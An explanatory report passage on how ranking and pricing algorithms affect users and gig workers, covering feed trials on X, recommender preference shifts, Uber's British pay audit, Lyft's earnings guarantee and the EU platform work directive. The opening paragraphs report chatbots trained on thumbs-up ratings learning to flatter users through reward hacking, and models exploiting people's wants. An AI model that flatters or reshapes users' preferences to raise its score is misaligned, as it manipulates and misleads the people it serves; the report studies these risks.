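*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later report on chatbots in commercial use, describes two models that predicted whether a user would carry on chatting and whether they would give a thumbs-up. Both agreed well with the developers' main measure of quality, but they were unsuitable as direct training targets because they were prone to reward hacking, which means raising a score in ways that defeat its purpose. For instance, users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, so a model trained on thumbs-up learns to flatter. After a failed experiment, the developers kept these predictions only as one score among several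 for ranking candidate answers. This reduces the pressure towards flattery but does not remove it, because the ranking can still favour flattering answers.

*Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which trained language models to win over simulated audiences, warns that optimised text may come to shape the tastes by which people judge it. It leaves open whether real audiences would lead models to behave the same way, since real people can check claims against what they know and penalise made-up ones. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for the worry that a system's objective gradually becomes the user's own wish, which the system then appears merely to serve. So far this is a hypothesis about long-term use. The experiments have found models exploiting people's wants, and occasionally discouraging an inconvenient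 one, but only within a conversation or two.

### Trials on real feeds

In the summer of 2023, X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between a feed ranked by its algorithm and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks.

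Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching on the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people differ) and shifted opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Users who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Party allegiance, hostility between parties and wellbeing did not change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that views on current issues are more malleable than political identity, which may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

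Switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it changed none of these opinions. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts users had started following in the meantime. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people who saw them began to follow conservative activists. They still followed those activists after the algorithm was switched off, so their chronological feeds included the activists' posts.

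This is the best evidence so far that a feed can have a lasting effect, but it may have changed the list of accounts people follow more than the people themselves. Researchers could separate the two by clearing the list and seeing whom people chose to follow again. The groups also differed from the start, because only 24% of participants had opted out of the default algorithm, and those people may respond differently. The trial also didn't show why the algorithm affected opinion. X's ranking could promote conservative posts because they attract replies today, even if changing people's opinions did nothing to increase the system's reward.

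Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, run with their owner Meta around the 2020 US election, found no effect on political attitudes from restoring a chronological feed or showing fewer like-minded sources. If an algorithmic feed changes attitudes early and the change lasts, as on X, tests that only switch the feed off would miss that change.

The largest trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), used a browser extension to re-rank Facebook, Reddit and X for 9,386 desktop users in the United States, for up to six months around the 2024 election. Its five alternative algorithms promoted constructive posts, added news from reliable outlets, or showed political posts likely to interest both parties. When the results were pooled, the algorithms reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between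 people's feelings for their own party and for the other shrank by 1.5 points, about as much as it grows in two and a half years.

| Outcome | X's algorithm switched on | X's algorithm switched off | Five alternative rankers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | engagement +0.14 s.d. | −0.06 s.d., not significant | minutes a day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 |
| Opinions on policy and news | 0.12 s.d. more conservative | no significant change | – |
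| Hostility between parties | no significant change | no significant change | −0.027 s.d. |
| Wellbeing | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |

The extra time people spent on X counts against the idea that its feed has perfected holding their attention. If X's ranking had already maximised time spent, any replacement would have reduced it. X may be maximising something else, and the browser extension could not reach phones, where most people use these sites. Still, outsiders using the extension increased a measure that the platform presumably cares about. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found something similar in a simulation, where a chronological feed reduced retweets by 1.5 per user on average but raised engagement in about a third of the simulated months. Real platforms seem less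 like the far-sighted learners in the simulations, which had thousands of attempts at learning a simple world.

Under the alternative rankers, an index of users' experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the rankers that added news or challenged political stereotypes. A platform that chose rankers by user satisfaction would have rejected the news ranker, which was one of only two that had a statistically significant effect on hostility on their own.

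Real feeds changed people's opinions and their feelings towards political opponents. The changes were small for any one person but could matter across an electorate. Policy priorities are a kind of want, but neither trial tested the theory's specific prediction that a feed leaves people with tastes that are easier or more profitable to satisfy.

### When satisfaction stops being evidence

Economists usually take a person's choices as evidence of what benefits them. This works if the person's tastes don't depend on whatever is being judged. Samuel Bowles argued in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998) that markets and other economic institutions shape the tastes and values of the people who live under them. If an institution helps to form people's wants and is judged only by how well it satisfies them, it will look better than it is.

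Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, give this a precise form. They represent a user's taste p and an item q as arrows of length one, and the user's rating of the item as p·q, which runs from −1 to 1 according to how closely the arrows align. After each showing, the taste moves to

p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length one,

where η is how impressionable the user is. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. Take η = 0.5 and an item the user barely likes, with a rating of 0.1. After five showings the rating is 0.61, and after ten it is 0.99. A recommender can therefore earn nearly perfect ratings by picking almost anything the user doesn't dislike and repeating it. The model leaves out boredom, which pushes the other way in real life, but where tastes do follow exposure, high ratings say little about whether the recommender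 chose well.

People can also stop wanting what they cannot get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called the resulting wants adaptive preferences, and illustrated them with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's contentment does not justify keeping the grapes out of reach. A reader whose feed never shows long articles may similarly stop missing them, and a survey would then record no unmet demand.

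The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a related process called value capture, in which a person starts with rich and rather vague values, encounters a simplified and usually numerical version of them, and begins to pursue that version instead. For example, someone buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up wanting more steps for their own sake. The law schools that reorganised themselves around a magazine's ranking formula are an institutional example, at least where staff came to believe in the rank rather than just fear it. Value capture requires only a fixed score, not a learning system, which makes it more likely in practice than the elaborate strategies in the simulations.

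In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that wants cannot be urgent if the producers who satisfy them also created them. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that almost every want beyond food, shelter and sex comes from other people. Nobody is born wanting novels or string quartets, but that doesn't make literature and music worthless. By the same reasoning, a feed that teaches someone to love jazz has done what a good teacher or an older sister might do.

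Hayek is right that a taste isn't discredited by coming from outside the person, but his reply doesn't solve Bowles's problem. Suppose that item B is a jazz record for one user and a slot-machine game for another. Both earn 3 and then 8, and the learner picks both for the same reason. Ten rounds of B are worth up to 80 by the new taste but 30 by the old one, by which A would have been worth 50. These scores are the same whether B is the record or the game. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) builds a formal model in which the same person's earlier and later selves can score one event differently.

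### Baselines for acceptable influence

We can say that a system has influenced someone too much only if we have a baseline, an account of the tastes that person should have had. Engineers have proposed several baselines, and the record and the game are a fair test of them.

The simplest baseline is the taste the user started with. Dean and Morgenstern show that a recommender can keep tastes roughly constant while still showing things the user likes, if its stock is varied enough. But a rule of keeping tastes constant would count both the record and the game as changes to avoid, and it would rule out most education. Carroll and colleagues use initial tastes as one of their "safe shifts", but they call the idea very crude and say they would not want a system that tried to keep people as they are.

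Their other baseline is the taste a user would develop under a random feed, which stands in for natural change and so allows for some growth. But a random feed also influences users, and its content depends on what is on the platform. If creators have learned from years of engagement ranking to make slot-machine games, a random sample will contain many of them.

Under a third proposal, the system would serve users according to the tastes they would have had if they had never used it. This removes the reward for changing users' tastes, because the changed tastes no longer count. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting recommendations based on their old tastes, unless the system could tell that change from one it had caused.

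Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that no causal baseline can work, because people welcome some of the changes a recommender causes. They propose asking users about their meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. The new jazz lover is probably glad to like jazz, while the player may wish the game had no hold on them, much as some people stay on a platform they wish did not exist. This is the only proposal here that separates the two cases, and it does so by the user's own standard. They also suggest asking for consent beforehand, on the model of film ratings, and showing users the preferences the system has inferred so that they can correct them.

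They concede that a system could change meta-preferences too. A player who spends long enough among enthusiasts may become proud of the habit. Meta-preferences seem to change more slowly than ordinary tastes, so asking people about them early, and again after a break from the system, would make them harder for the system to change. But asking takes effort, and a platform that profits from the game has little reason to do it.

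Krueger and colleagues suggest removing the reward for changing tastes, which avoids having to decide which tastes are good. Such a system would not resist a change that came from a good argument, whereas one with an incentive to preserve tastes would. They moved learners between separate groups of users so that no learner would be rewarded for a change it had made. This worked in the simple tests but failed on the toy news site. Success would not have been enough anyway, because Carroll and colleagues' short-sighted recommender had no incentive to influence later tastes and still pulled its users towards one spot.

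## What has automated dispatch and pay done to drivers and couriers?

Hourly earnings are a plainer measure of how drivers and couriers have fared than any we have for feeds, where we must decide which of a user's tastes should count. But the platforms hold the earnings data, and outsiders rarely see it. The fullest independent data comes from Britain, where *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tracked Uber drivers' pay before and after the firm changed how it sets fares.

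### An audit of Uber in Britain

Uber originally priced British trips by distance and duration and kept a fixed share of the fare, known as the take rate, which was 20% at first and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and extended it across the country by that summer. The software now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the location, the time, the chance that either side will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Drivers no longer see the fare, and Uber forbids them to ask passengers about it.

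Data protection law in Britain and the EU entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, used this right on behalf of 258 drivers, and Uber typically sent back 40 to 45 files for each. Researchers at Oxford cleaned and joined the files, and worked with drivers and organisers to choose what to measure. The audit covers more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024 and uses Uber's own records instead of screenshots or drivers' memories.

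Hourly pay depends on what counts as an hour of work. Uber pays from the moment a driver accepts a trip until drop-off. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a wider definition, which includes the time a driver spends logged in and waiting for a request. These are the averages on both definitions, after inflation but before fuel, insurance and other costs:

| Pay per hour | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
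|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting included | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Waiting left out | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Roughly four fifths of the drop came from longer waits, and one fifth from lower pay for the driving itself. Uber paid for about 60% of logged-in time in the first year (£22.20 divided by £37.01) and 53% in the following year. If the share had stayed at 60%, pay with waiting included would have fallen only to about £21.54.

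These averages cover whoever was driving in each year. Binns and colleagues also tracked the 114 drivers who had records throughout the two years. These drivers' average hourly pay fell 8%, from £18.52 to £17.07, with 93 earning less per hour and 21 earning more. The two pay figures are probably not adjusted for inflation, because Binns and colleagues describe the fall as larger than the one for all drivers, which was 14% in real terms.

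Drivers whose pay rose and drivers whose pay fell had earned similar amounts beforehand. The gap that then opened is weaker evidence of growing inequality than Binns and colleagues take it to be, because sorting people by whether their pay rose or fell will produce such a gap anyway. The audit found no clear difference in hours or experience between the two groups, although drivers whose pay held up had accepted somewhat more of the trips they were offered.

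### How the average stayed at 25%

Uber says its cut has remained stable, and its mean share of the fare was 25% both before and after the change. But the median after the change was 29%, and only 46% of drivers still kept an average of 75% or more of the fare. Uber took over half the fare on some trips and paid the driver more than the passenger had paid on others.

A mean of this kind counts a cheap trip and an expensive one equally, so it can stay still while money moves. Take three trips with fares of £10, £20 and £30:

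| Fare | Uber's cut at a fixed 25% | New take rate | Uber's new cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £2.50 | 5% | £0.50 |
| £20 | £5.00 | 30% | £6.00 |
| £30 | £7.50 | 40% | £12.00 |
| Total: £60 | £15.00 | Mean: 25% | £18.50 |

The mean take rate is still 25%, and the median is 30%. Passengers pay the same as before, but Uber's income has risen from £15 to £18.50 and the drivers' has fallen from £45 to £41.50. This happens when Uber applies its higher rates to the more expensive trips, a pattern Binns and colleagues found in the records. As the fare per minute rose, so did Uber's share, and the driver earned less money per minute. Under a fixed commission, drivers gained from every increase in fares, but that is no longer assured.

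The audit also estimates that Uber's surplus, the revenue left after paying the driver, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour on a trip. This is the least secure of the audit's main figures. A year of fares is missing from Uber's files, so the earlier period runs from January 2020 to February 2022 and includes a year in which the recorded commission was 20%. Binns and colleagues also do not mention adjusting the surplus for inflation, and British prices rose steeply between the two periods. Part of the 38% rise therefore probably has causes other than dynamic pricing.

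### Could drivers still predict their pay?

An experienced driver knows roughly what an airport run at six in the morning will pay. To test whether such knowledge still held after the change, Binns and colleagues trained a linear regression, a formula that adds up weighted factors, on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in a later year. The formula used more than 60 facts about each trip, such as its distance, duration and time of day. They scored it by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for predictions worse than that.

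Before 2023, a formula from one year usually worked well on the next, apart from a failure when the pandemic began. The 2021 formula scored 0.837 on trips from 2022. The 2022 formula then scored −54 on trips from 2023. Binns and colleagues conclude that drivers' accumulated knowledge may no longer help them, though they add that drivers could rebuild it if the new system stays put. The scores for each training year from 2017 are as follows:

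| Trained on trips from | Score on 2023 | Score on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.787 | 0.828 |
| 2018 | −9.888 | 0.630 |
| 2019 | −0.739 | 0.833 |
| 2020 | −5.625 | 0.711 |
| 2021 | −20.144 | 0.434 |
| 2022 | −54.023 | −0.219 |
| 2023 | 0.858 | 0.886 |

The table doesn't support the conclusion very well. Formulas from 2017 and 2019 predicted pay in 2024 almost as accurately as the one from 2023. If dynamic pricing had broken the link between a trip's features and its pay, the old formulas should have failed too. A score as low as −54 means some predictions were very wrong, which can happen when a field in the data changes its meaning. At least one field in Uber's files did so in February 2022 and changed back a year later. The formulas also predicted pay only for trips whose details were already known, so they could not test what drivers most need to know, which is how long they will wait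 and what the app will offer them next.

### What caused the fall?

Binns and colleagues say their study cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability, because passenger demand, traffic, the number of drivers and drivers' habits all changed over the same period. They attribute only some findings directly to the new system, such as the spread of take rates. Their 258 volunteers, out of about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, signed up with a campaigning organisation and may have had more trouble with Uber than most drivers.

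Most of the fall came from longer waits, which an increase in the number of drivers could also explain. Drivers in the research sessions complained of an influx, and one put it at 10,000. An influx that large would have lengthened waits under the old fares too. Uber has little reason to limit the number of drivers, because it doesn't pay them for waiting and having more of them idle gets cars to passengers sooner. The audit is therefore better evidence against the combination of open recruitment, unpaid waiting and Uber's variable cut than against the pricing formula alone.

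Uber rejected the findings. In TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), a spokesperson said the firm did not recognise the figures. The spokesperson added that UK drivers had taken home over £1 billion between January and March 2025, more than in the same period a year earlier, and that each driver received a weekly summary of how much Uber and the driver each received. But total earnings can rise even if hourly pay falls, because more people are driving or they are driving for longer, and a weekly summary does not show what Uber kept from a particular trip. Uber has every driver's records and could settle the matter by publishing hourly pay, including waiting time.

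### What flexible hours and surge pricing are worth

Drivers can start and stop work whenever they like, a benefit that an hourly wage does not capture. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2019) valued this flexibility by estimating each driver's reservation wage, the lowest pay for which they would work in a given hour, and how it changed from hour to hour.

Suppose driving pays $20 an hour. A driver would work on Tuesday evening for as little as $10 an hour, but on Wednesday her child is ill and she would want at least $30. If she can choose, she works only on Tuesday and earns $10 an hour more than her minimum. A job that required both evenings would pay her $10 an hour less than her minimum on Wednesday, which would cancel out Tuesday's gain.

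Chen and colleagues inferred such minimums from the hours that nearly 200,000 American drivers chose to work between September 2015 and April 2016. They found that drivers gained more than twice as much as they would under less flexible arrangements, and that with inflexible hours at the same pay, they would have cut their working time by more than two thirds. *The Value of Flexible Work Is Higher Than You May Think* (Greszler, 2017), a summary for the conservative Heritage Foundation think tank, cites an early version of the study in which the benefit was about $150 a week for the average driver.

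Uber supplied the data, one of the researchers worked there, and another held its stock options. The result is still plausible, at least for people who had already chosen this kind of work. The working paper (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges that such people probably value flexibility more than others do. The study also describes a different pay system. In 2015 and 2016 Uber took a set fee, and drivers' pay rose in proportion when fares surged. The study therefore shows that choosing one's hours is valuable, and a platform could offer this without hiding the fare or varying its cut.

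The working paper also describes a drawback of flexibility. Because anyone can log on at any time, hourly earnings settle at the lowest amount that would bring in another driver. Hall (2026), in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, likewise reports that the supply of drivers responds very strongly to pay. When earnings rise, more people drive and each driver waits longer for trips, which offsets some of the increase.

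Surge pricing raises fares where and when cars are scarce. *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) used Uber data to model riders, drivers and matching, and compared surge pricing with a uniform price that Uber would set. For every $100 of fares, surge pricing made riders $3.57 better off and drivers 98 cents worse off, and reduced Uber's current profits by 50 cents. The net gain was a little over $2. Riders at all income levels benefited. Drivers who worked long hours lost the most, especially women.

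Castillo's estimates depend heavily on the details of the model. An early draft, Castillo (2020), which used data from Houston, put the riders' gain at $6.97 per $100, nearly twice the published figure. Even so, the study found that riders gained from this version of the pricing software, partly at the expense of full-time drivers. This is evidence against the view that the platform profits from such software at everyone else's expense. The findings don't establish what happened in Britain after 2023, where Uber separated the driver's pay from the fare.

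### Working without knowing the rules

Under the older surge pricing, pay varied, but the app showed drivers the multiplier before a trip, so they could see the rule at work. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners*, a study by Uber researchers, used an outage that hid the surge map from some drivers in ten cities, and found that seeing the map explained 10% to 60% of drivers' decisions about where to go. Workers who don't know the rules have to guess, and their guesses also change their behaviour.

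One driver in the Oxford sessions described turning down two trips, then getting no offers and wondering whether the system was ignoring him. He decided to accept the next trip "whether it suits me or not". Drivers can feel this pressure even if Uber doesn't penalise refusals. Suppose a trip pays £2 less than a driver would normally take, and the driver thinks there is a one-in-five chance that refusing will lose £15 of later work. The expected loss from refusing is £3, so it makes sense to accept. If there is no penalty, the driver has given up £2 unnecessarily but won't find out, because accepting the trip doesn't show what would have happened after a refusal.

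Uncertain pay also lengthens the day for drivers who need to earn a set amount. At the audit's average hourly pay, earning £200 took nine hours before dynamic pricing and ten and a half in the following year. *The human price of dynamic pay*, Sharp's collection of 11 interviews for Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC), describes a London driver, Khurram, who went from working ten hours a day to twelve and slept at least two hours less. He took a 31-mile round trip to Heathrow for £22 because he assumed that someone else would if he didn't. Another driver, Mehmet, objected to having six seconds to decide on each offer. He said that flexibility was largely hype, since he earned nothing unless he worked when passengers wanted to travel. The TUC published these cases as part of its campaign against dynamic pay, so they illustrate how the pressure works but cannot show how many drivers feel it.

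Indian couriers face rules that change even faster. In *Forced Volatility*, Sekharan, Kasliwal and colleagues (2026) studied Blinkit, which delivers groceries within minutes from small neighbourhood warehouses. Blinkit's rates change several times a day with order size, the weather and the number of riders available. The researchers worked with a union in Delhi and asked riders to send screenshots of their pay to a chatbot. Many riders dropped out or left the job, and the final data cover only 41 orders and 23 weekly records.

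An average order paid 48 rupees (about half a US dollar) for about 5 kilometres and 20 minutes. Each extra kilometre added 6.4 rupees, but the researchers detected no extra pay for additional minutes once they had allowed for distance. Riders said they got no more for waiting at the locked gates of a housing estate or climbing several flights of stairs. Distance and time together explained 55% of the variation in pay, and the riders had no way of working out the rest.

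Incentive payments made up 23.5% of weekly earnings on average. Bonuses for completing a set number of orders change when it makes financial sense to stop working. If the bonus is 200 rupees for 20 orders in a day, a rider who has completed 18 will earn almost 300 rupees from the next two, compared with 96 without the bonus. Even a tired rider will probably carry on. If the target changes the next day, the rider can't plan around it.

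Sekharan and colleagues argue that Blinkit uses incentives to control labour, because incentives made up a larger share of earnings in weeks when pay per order was low. The evidence is thin, since there are only 23 records and a fixed bonus would make up a larger share of a smaller total anyway. The riders' own accounts are more informative. They reported that new riders earned more and that pay declined over time. They also said that after a strike, managers raised rates for a few days and then cut them below the level that had provoked the strike.

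Software sets most of Blinkit's courier pay rates, but managers step in during rain or strikes. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2025) interviewed 16 Indian gig workers, who received most decisions through an app but believed that people ultimately controlled the rules. They were right that people write the rules, even where software made the individual decisions. Many had taken the work because they lacked alternatives, which makes a wrong guess about the rules more harmful to them.

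### A guaranteed share at Lyft

If hidden rules and a variable cut harm drivers, disclosing the split and limiting the cut should help. Lyft began doing both on 6 February 2024. In its larger American markets, it guaranteed drivers at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week, after taxes and other outside fees. It also began showing them what the passenger paid for each trip and how much Lyft kept.

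The guarantee applies to the week's total, so Lyft can still take half of a single fare. But it does protect drivers against the kind of shift that doesn't show up in an average of take rates. In the three-trip example, the drivers received £41.50 out of £60. A 70% guarantee would entitle them to £42, so the platform would owe them another 50p.

Lyft extended the scheme to the rest of the country three months later. That delay let Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, compare drivers in Los Angeles with drivers in two neighbouring markets, using about 47 million rides. Drivers entered the scheme when they first ended a trip in Los Angeles. Li and colleagues estimated in four ways how the scheme affected drivers' weekly hours, which rose by 8.6% to 33.3%. Lyft's hourly revenue from these drivers also rose, by at least 10.5%.

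The lowest estimate, 8.6%, is the safest. Drivers had to complete a trip in Los Angeles to join, so everyone who joined in a given week was working that week. Comparing them with people who may not have been working will exaggerate the effect. The 8.6% estimate reduces this problem by comparing 1,335 regular Los Angeles drivers with themselves a year earlier.

Li and colleagues also report that hourly earnings rose by at least 18%, but this does not mean that an hour's work paid 18% more. They count a driver's hourly earnings as zero for any week without a trip, so the average rises when people drive in more weeks. Lyft's data did not record when drivers became available, so the study counts hours only from accepting a trip to drop-off. It therefore leaves out unpaid waiting, which accounted for most of the fall in the British audit.

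Li and colleagues' study is more informative about why drivers responded. Some drivers had already received more than the guaranteed 70% in each of the 13 weeks before the scheme, so the guarantee was unlikely to raise their pay. Their hours still rose by 30.7%, compared with 41.7% for everyone else. Both figures come from the method that gives the largest effects, so the gap between them matters more than their size. Li and colleagues suggest that transparency may have mattered more than the guarantee. The comparison can't fully separate the two, because drivers who had always been above the floor may still have valued knowing it was there. Drivers whose hourly earnings had been steady responded strongly, while those with the most variable earnings showed no clear response. Li and colleagues think this suggests the scheme appealed to people who dislike uncertainty.

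Drivers also used the new information, taking a larger share of their trips in busy areas and at peak times and cancelling slightly more of the trips they had accepted. Li and colleagues conclude that such guarantees could be a workable substitute for minimum pay laws, which goes beyond their evidence. Preliminary results suggest that drivers who also worked for other apps responded more, so some of the extra hours probably came from Lyft's competitors. If every firm offered a guarantee, it would not draw hours from competitors in this way.

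Drivers guaranteed 70% of fares can also still earn very little if passengers are scarce. Hall describes a different proposal, a dollar cap on the gap between what the rider pays and what the driver gets. A platform can increase its income under a percentage limit by raising fares, but under a dollar cap it can do so only by serving more trips.

### Europe's directive and its missed deadline

Lyft chose its own rule and can withdraw it, but the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, requires every member state to write rules for such firms into national law. Those laws must presume that a person is an employee if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

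The directive also regulates automated decisions, including those that set the price of an individual job. Most of these duties protect the self-employed as well as employees:

| Subject | What platforms must do |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Explain the main factors behind automated decisions and their relative importance, by the first working day and before any change that affects working conditions |
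| Explanation and review | Give reasons for a decision on request, and answer a request for review within two weeks |
| Human decisions | Leave it to a person to suspend or close an account |
| Evaluation | Assess the effects of automated decisions on workers at least every two years |
| Personal data | Not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, collect data while they are off duty, or predict whether they will join a union |

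If the directive had applied in Britain in 2023, Uber would have had to tell London drivers before the change what would determine their pay and how much each factor counted. Drivers who suspected they were being penalised for refusing trips could have asked whether refusals affected later offers. But the directive does not ban dynamic pay, limit the take rate or require platforms to disclose their cut of each fare, as Lyft now does.

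Member states had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the directive, and most did not. In late November, Human Rights Watch found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws, and that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Lithuania brought the total to four by the deadline, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver, summarised in Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). The Hungarian news site 444, citing the same survey, reports that about ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into effect.

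The count slightly understates existing protection. Malta and Cyprus already have laws that give platform workers employment status, and Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* notes that Spain and Belgium introduced their own presumptions of employment in 2021 and 2023. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times reported. The Commission can take governments that don't act to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay with a different directive. Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the platform work directive. Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, told EUobserver that the Czech government might use the new law to weaken protection for workers in other sectors.

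Even a complete set of national laws would leave open whether time between jobs counts as work, because the directive does not say. Gig workers in several countries told Human Rights Watch that they spent 30% to 50% of their working hours waiting without pay. The presumption of employment could help indirectly. Employees are generally entitled to any legal minimum wage, so a court would then have to decide which hours it covers. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in Uber drivers' favour on that question in 2021, but Uber still pays them only from accepting a trip to drop-off.

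## How does use of a system turn into dependence on it?

A commuter who checks a navigation app on a familiar road relies on it but does not depend on it, because she could manage without it. A driver in a town with only one ride-hailing app does depend on it if he has no other way to pay the rent, even though he can delete it in seconds. He can be dependent without being locked in. Lock-in means that switching is so difficult or expensive that leaving is worse than staying, even if another system is as good or better. Drivers who object to unpaid waiting can log off, but Uber has little reason to care unless many of them have somewhere better to go.

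### Emerson's rule

The sociologist Richard Emerson traced power back to dependence. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relation between two parties and not to either of them alone, so that "X has power" means nothing until we add over whom. His rule is

power of A over B = dependence of B on A.

A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A controls, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, given the money and effort that would take. A can depend on B in the same way. Uber needs drivers, but it can replace any one of them within minutes, while the driver may have no alternative to Uber.

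Emerson took this rule as a premise and left experiments to establish how need and alternatives combine. The rule is useful because it shows how power can grow without anybody seeking it. In his example, two children, A and B, have only each other to play with. A third child moves in and befriends A but not B. A now needs B less, and Emerson predicts that A will gradually come to dominate B, even if none of the children understands why. Similarly, each new driver who signs up makes a platform slightly less dependent on its existing drivers.

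Emerson also described cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes their values so that the stronger party's demands hurt less. A driver expected to work nights might come to think of himself as a night person. This makes the relation more comfortable but doesn't change the imbalance, so contentment is a poor guide to how dependent someone is.

### The cost of moving

Suppose a freelance translator earns $500 a week on one platform. A rival would pay her $550 a week once she had a record there, but without ratings she would earn only $250 a week for the first ten weeks. Over one year, she would earn $26,000 by staying and $25,600 by moving, but over two years she would earn $2,200 more by moving. Whether she is locked in therefore depends on how long she can wait for the gain, and a translator with no savings may never be able to move. If she plans only a year ahead, her present platform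 could take nearly $400 more from her annual earnings without losing her.

Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, analysed 170,000 jobs posted on a large freelancing site between 2008 and 2010. Buyers could see each applicant's skills, education, experience and past feedback. An improvement of one standard deviation in an index of workers' characteristics affected demand as much as a 38% change in wages. A freelancer who leaves the site can take her skills and education with her, but usually not her feedback.

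Yet the record that makes it hard for her to leave the platform also strengthens her position with buyers. In an average month, about 16,600 people applied for 5,600 jobs on the site, and only 1,100 were hired. Despite this competition, Stanton and Thomas estimate that hired workers earned $1.97 an hour more than the minimum they would have accepted, or 46% of the total gain that workers and buyers shared. Buyers did not regard workers as interchangeable, and the average buyer considered only 18 of them before choosing. The data come from before the site recommended workers by algorithm, which might increase competition by making workers easier to compare, although 113 workers surveyed in 2023 reported similar margins. A freelancer can therefore be in a fairly strong position with each buyer but a weak one with the platform, as Emerson's point about relations would lead us to expect.

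### When everyone else is already there

A system has network effects if it becomes more useful to each person as others join. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how such increasing returns can turn a lead gained by chance into a lasting monopoly.

Suppose sellers arrive one at a time and choose between two marketplaces, A and B. Half of them prefer A's tools and half prefer B's, in each case by 4 points. Each seller already on a marketplace attracts buyers and adds 1 point to its value. At first, newcomers choose the marketplace whose tools they prefer. But if A happens to get 5 sellers ahead, every later seller will choose A, even those who prefer B's tools, because A's lead adds 5 points and B's tools are worth only 4 more to them. If sellers arrive in random order, one marketplace will reach a 5-seller lead after 25 sellers on average.

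Nobody could have predicted the winner from the sellers' tastes, which were evenly split. Later sellers who prefer B's tools still choose sensibly when they join A, and each one who joins makes it harder for the next to choose B. The model assumes that a seller must pick one marketplace and stay there. Economists have also disputed how often the worse product wins in practice. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the usual example, the QWERTY keyboard, relies on poor evidence that its rival was better.

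### Skills and rivals that disappear

Use can also weaken the skills a person would need to stop using a system. The neuroscientists Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported in 2020 that drivers who had used satellite navigation more had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their way unaided. They retested 13 of their 50 participants three years later, and those who had used satellite navigation most in the meantime had declined most. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported a similar decline among experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel, the share of examinations without the software in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. The navigation sample is tiny, and the Polish study compared two periods without randomising, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Neither study concerns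 an allocation system, but a driver who has always gone where the app sent him may likewise never learn where to find passengers without it.

Delegating a choice can have the same effect on knowledge of the market. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (Rothschild, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI agents that search and buy on a user's behalf. The user sees a recommendation, or just the completed purchase, but not the options the agent discarded. If the recommendations seem good, people may stop exploring, which removes one of the ways better options get discovered in a market. The paper argues this about systems that are still taking shape and does not measure the effect. But someone who never sees the alternatives will struggle to tell how good their outside option is.

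People who keep their skills can still become dependent on a system if the alternative to it disappears. Imagine a radio taxi office that costs $2,000 a week to run and splits the bill among 100 drivers, at $20 each. Fifty drivers leave for an app, so the rest pay $40 each. Some of them leave because of the higher fee, which raises each remaining driver's share again, until the office closes. The last drivers never wanted the app, but it is now their only option. Reopening the office would require dozens of drivers and their customers to return at about the same time.

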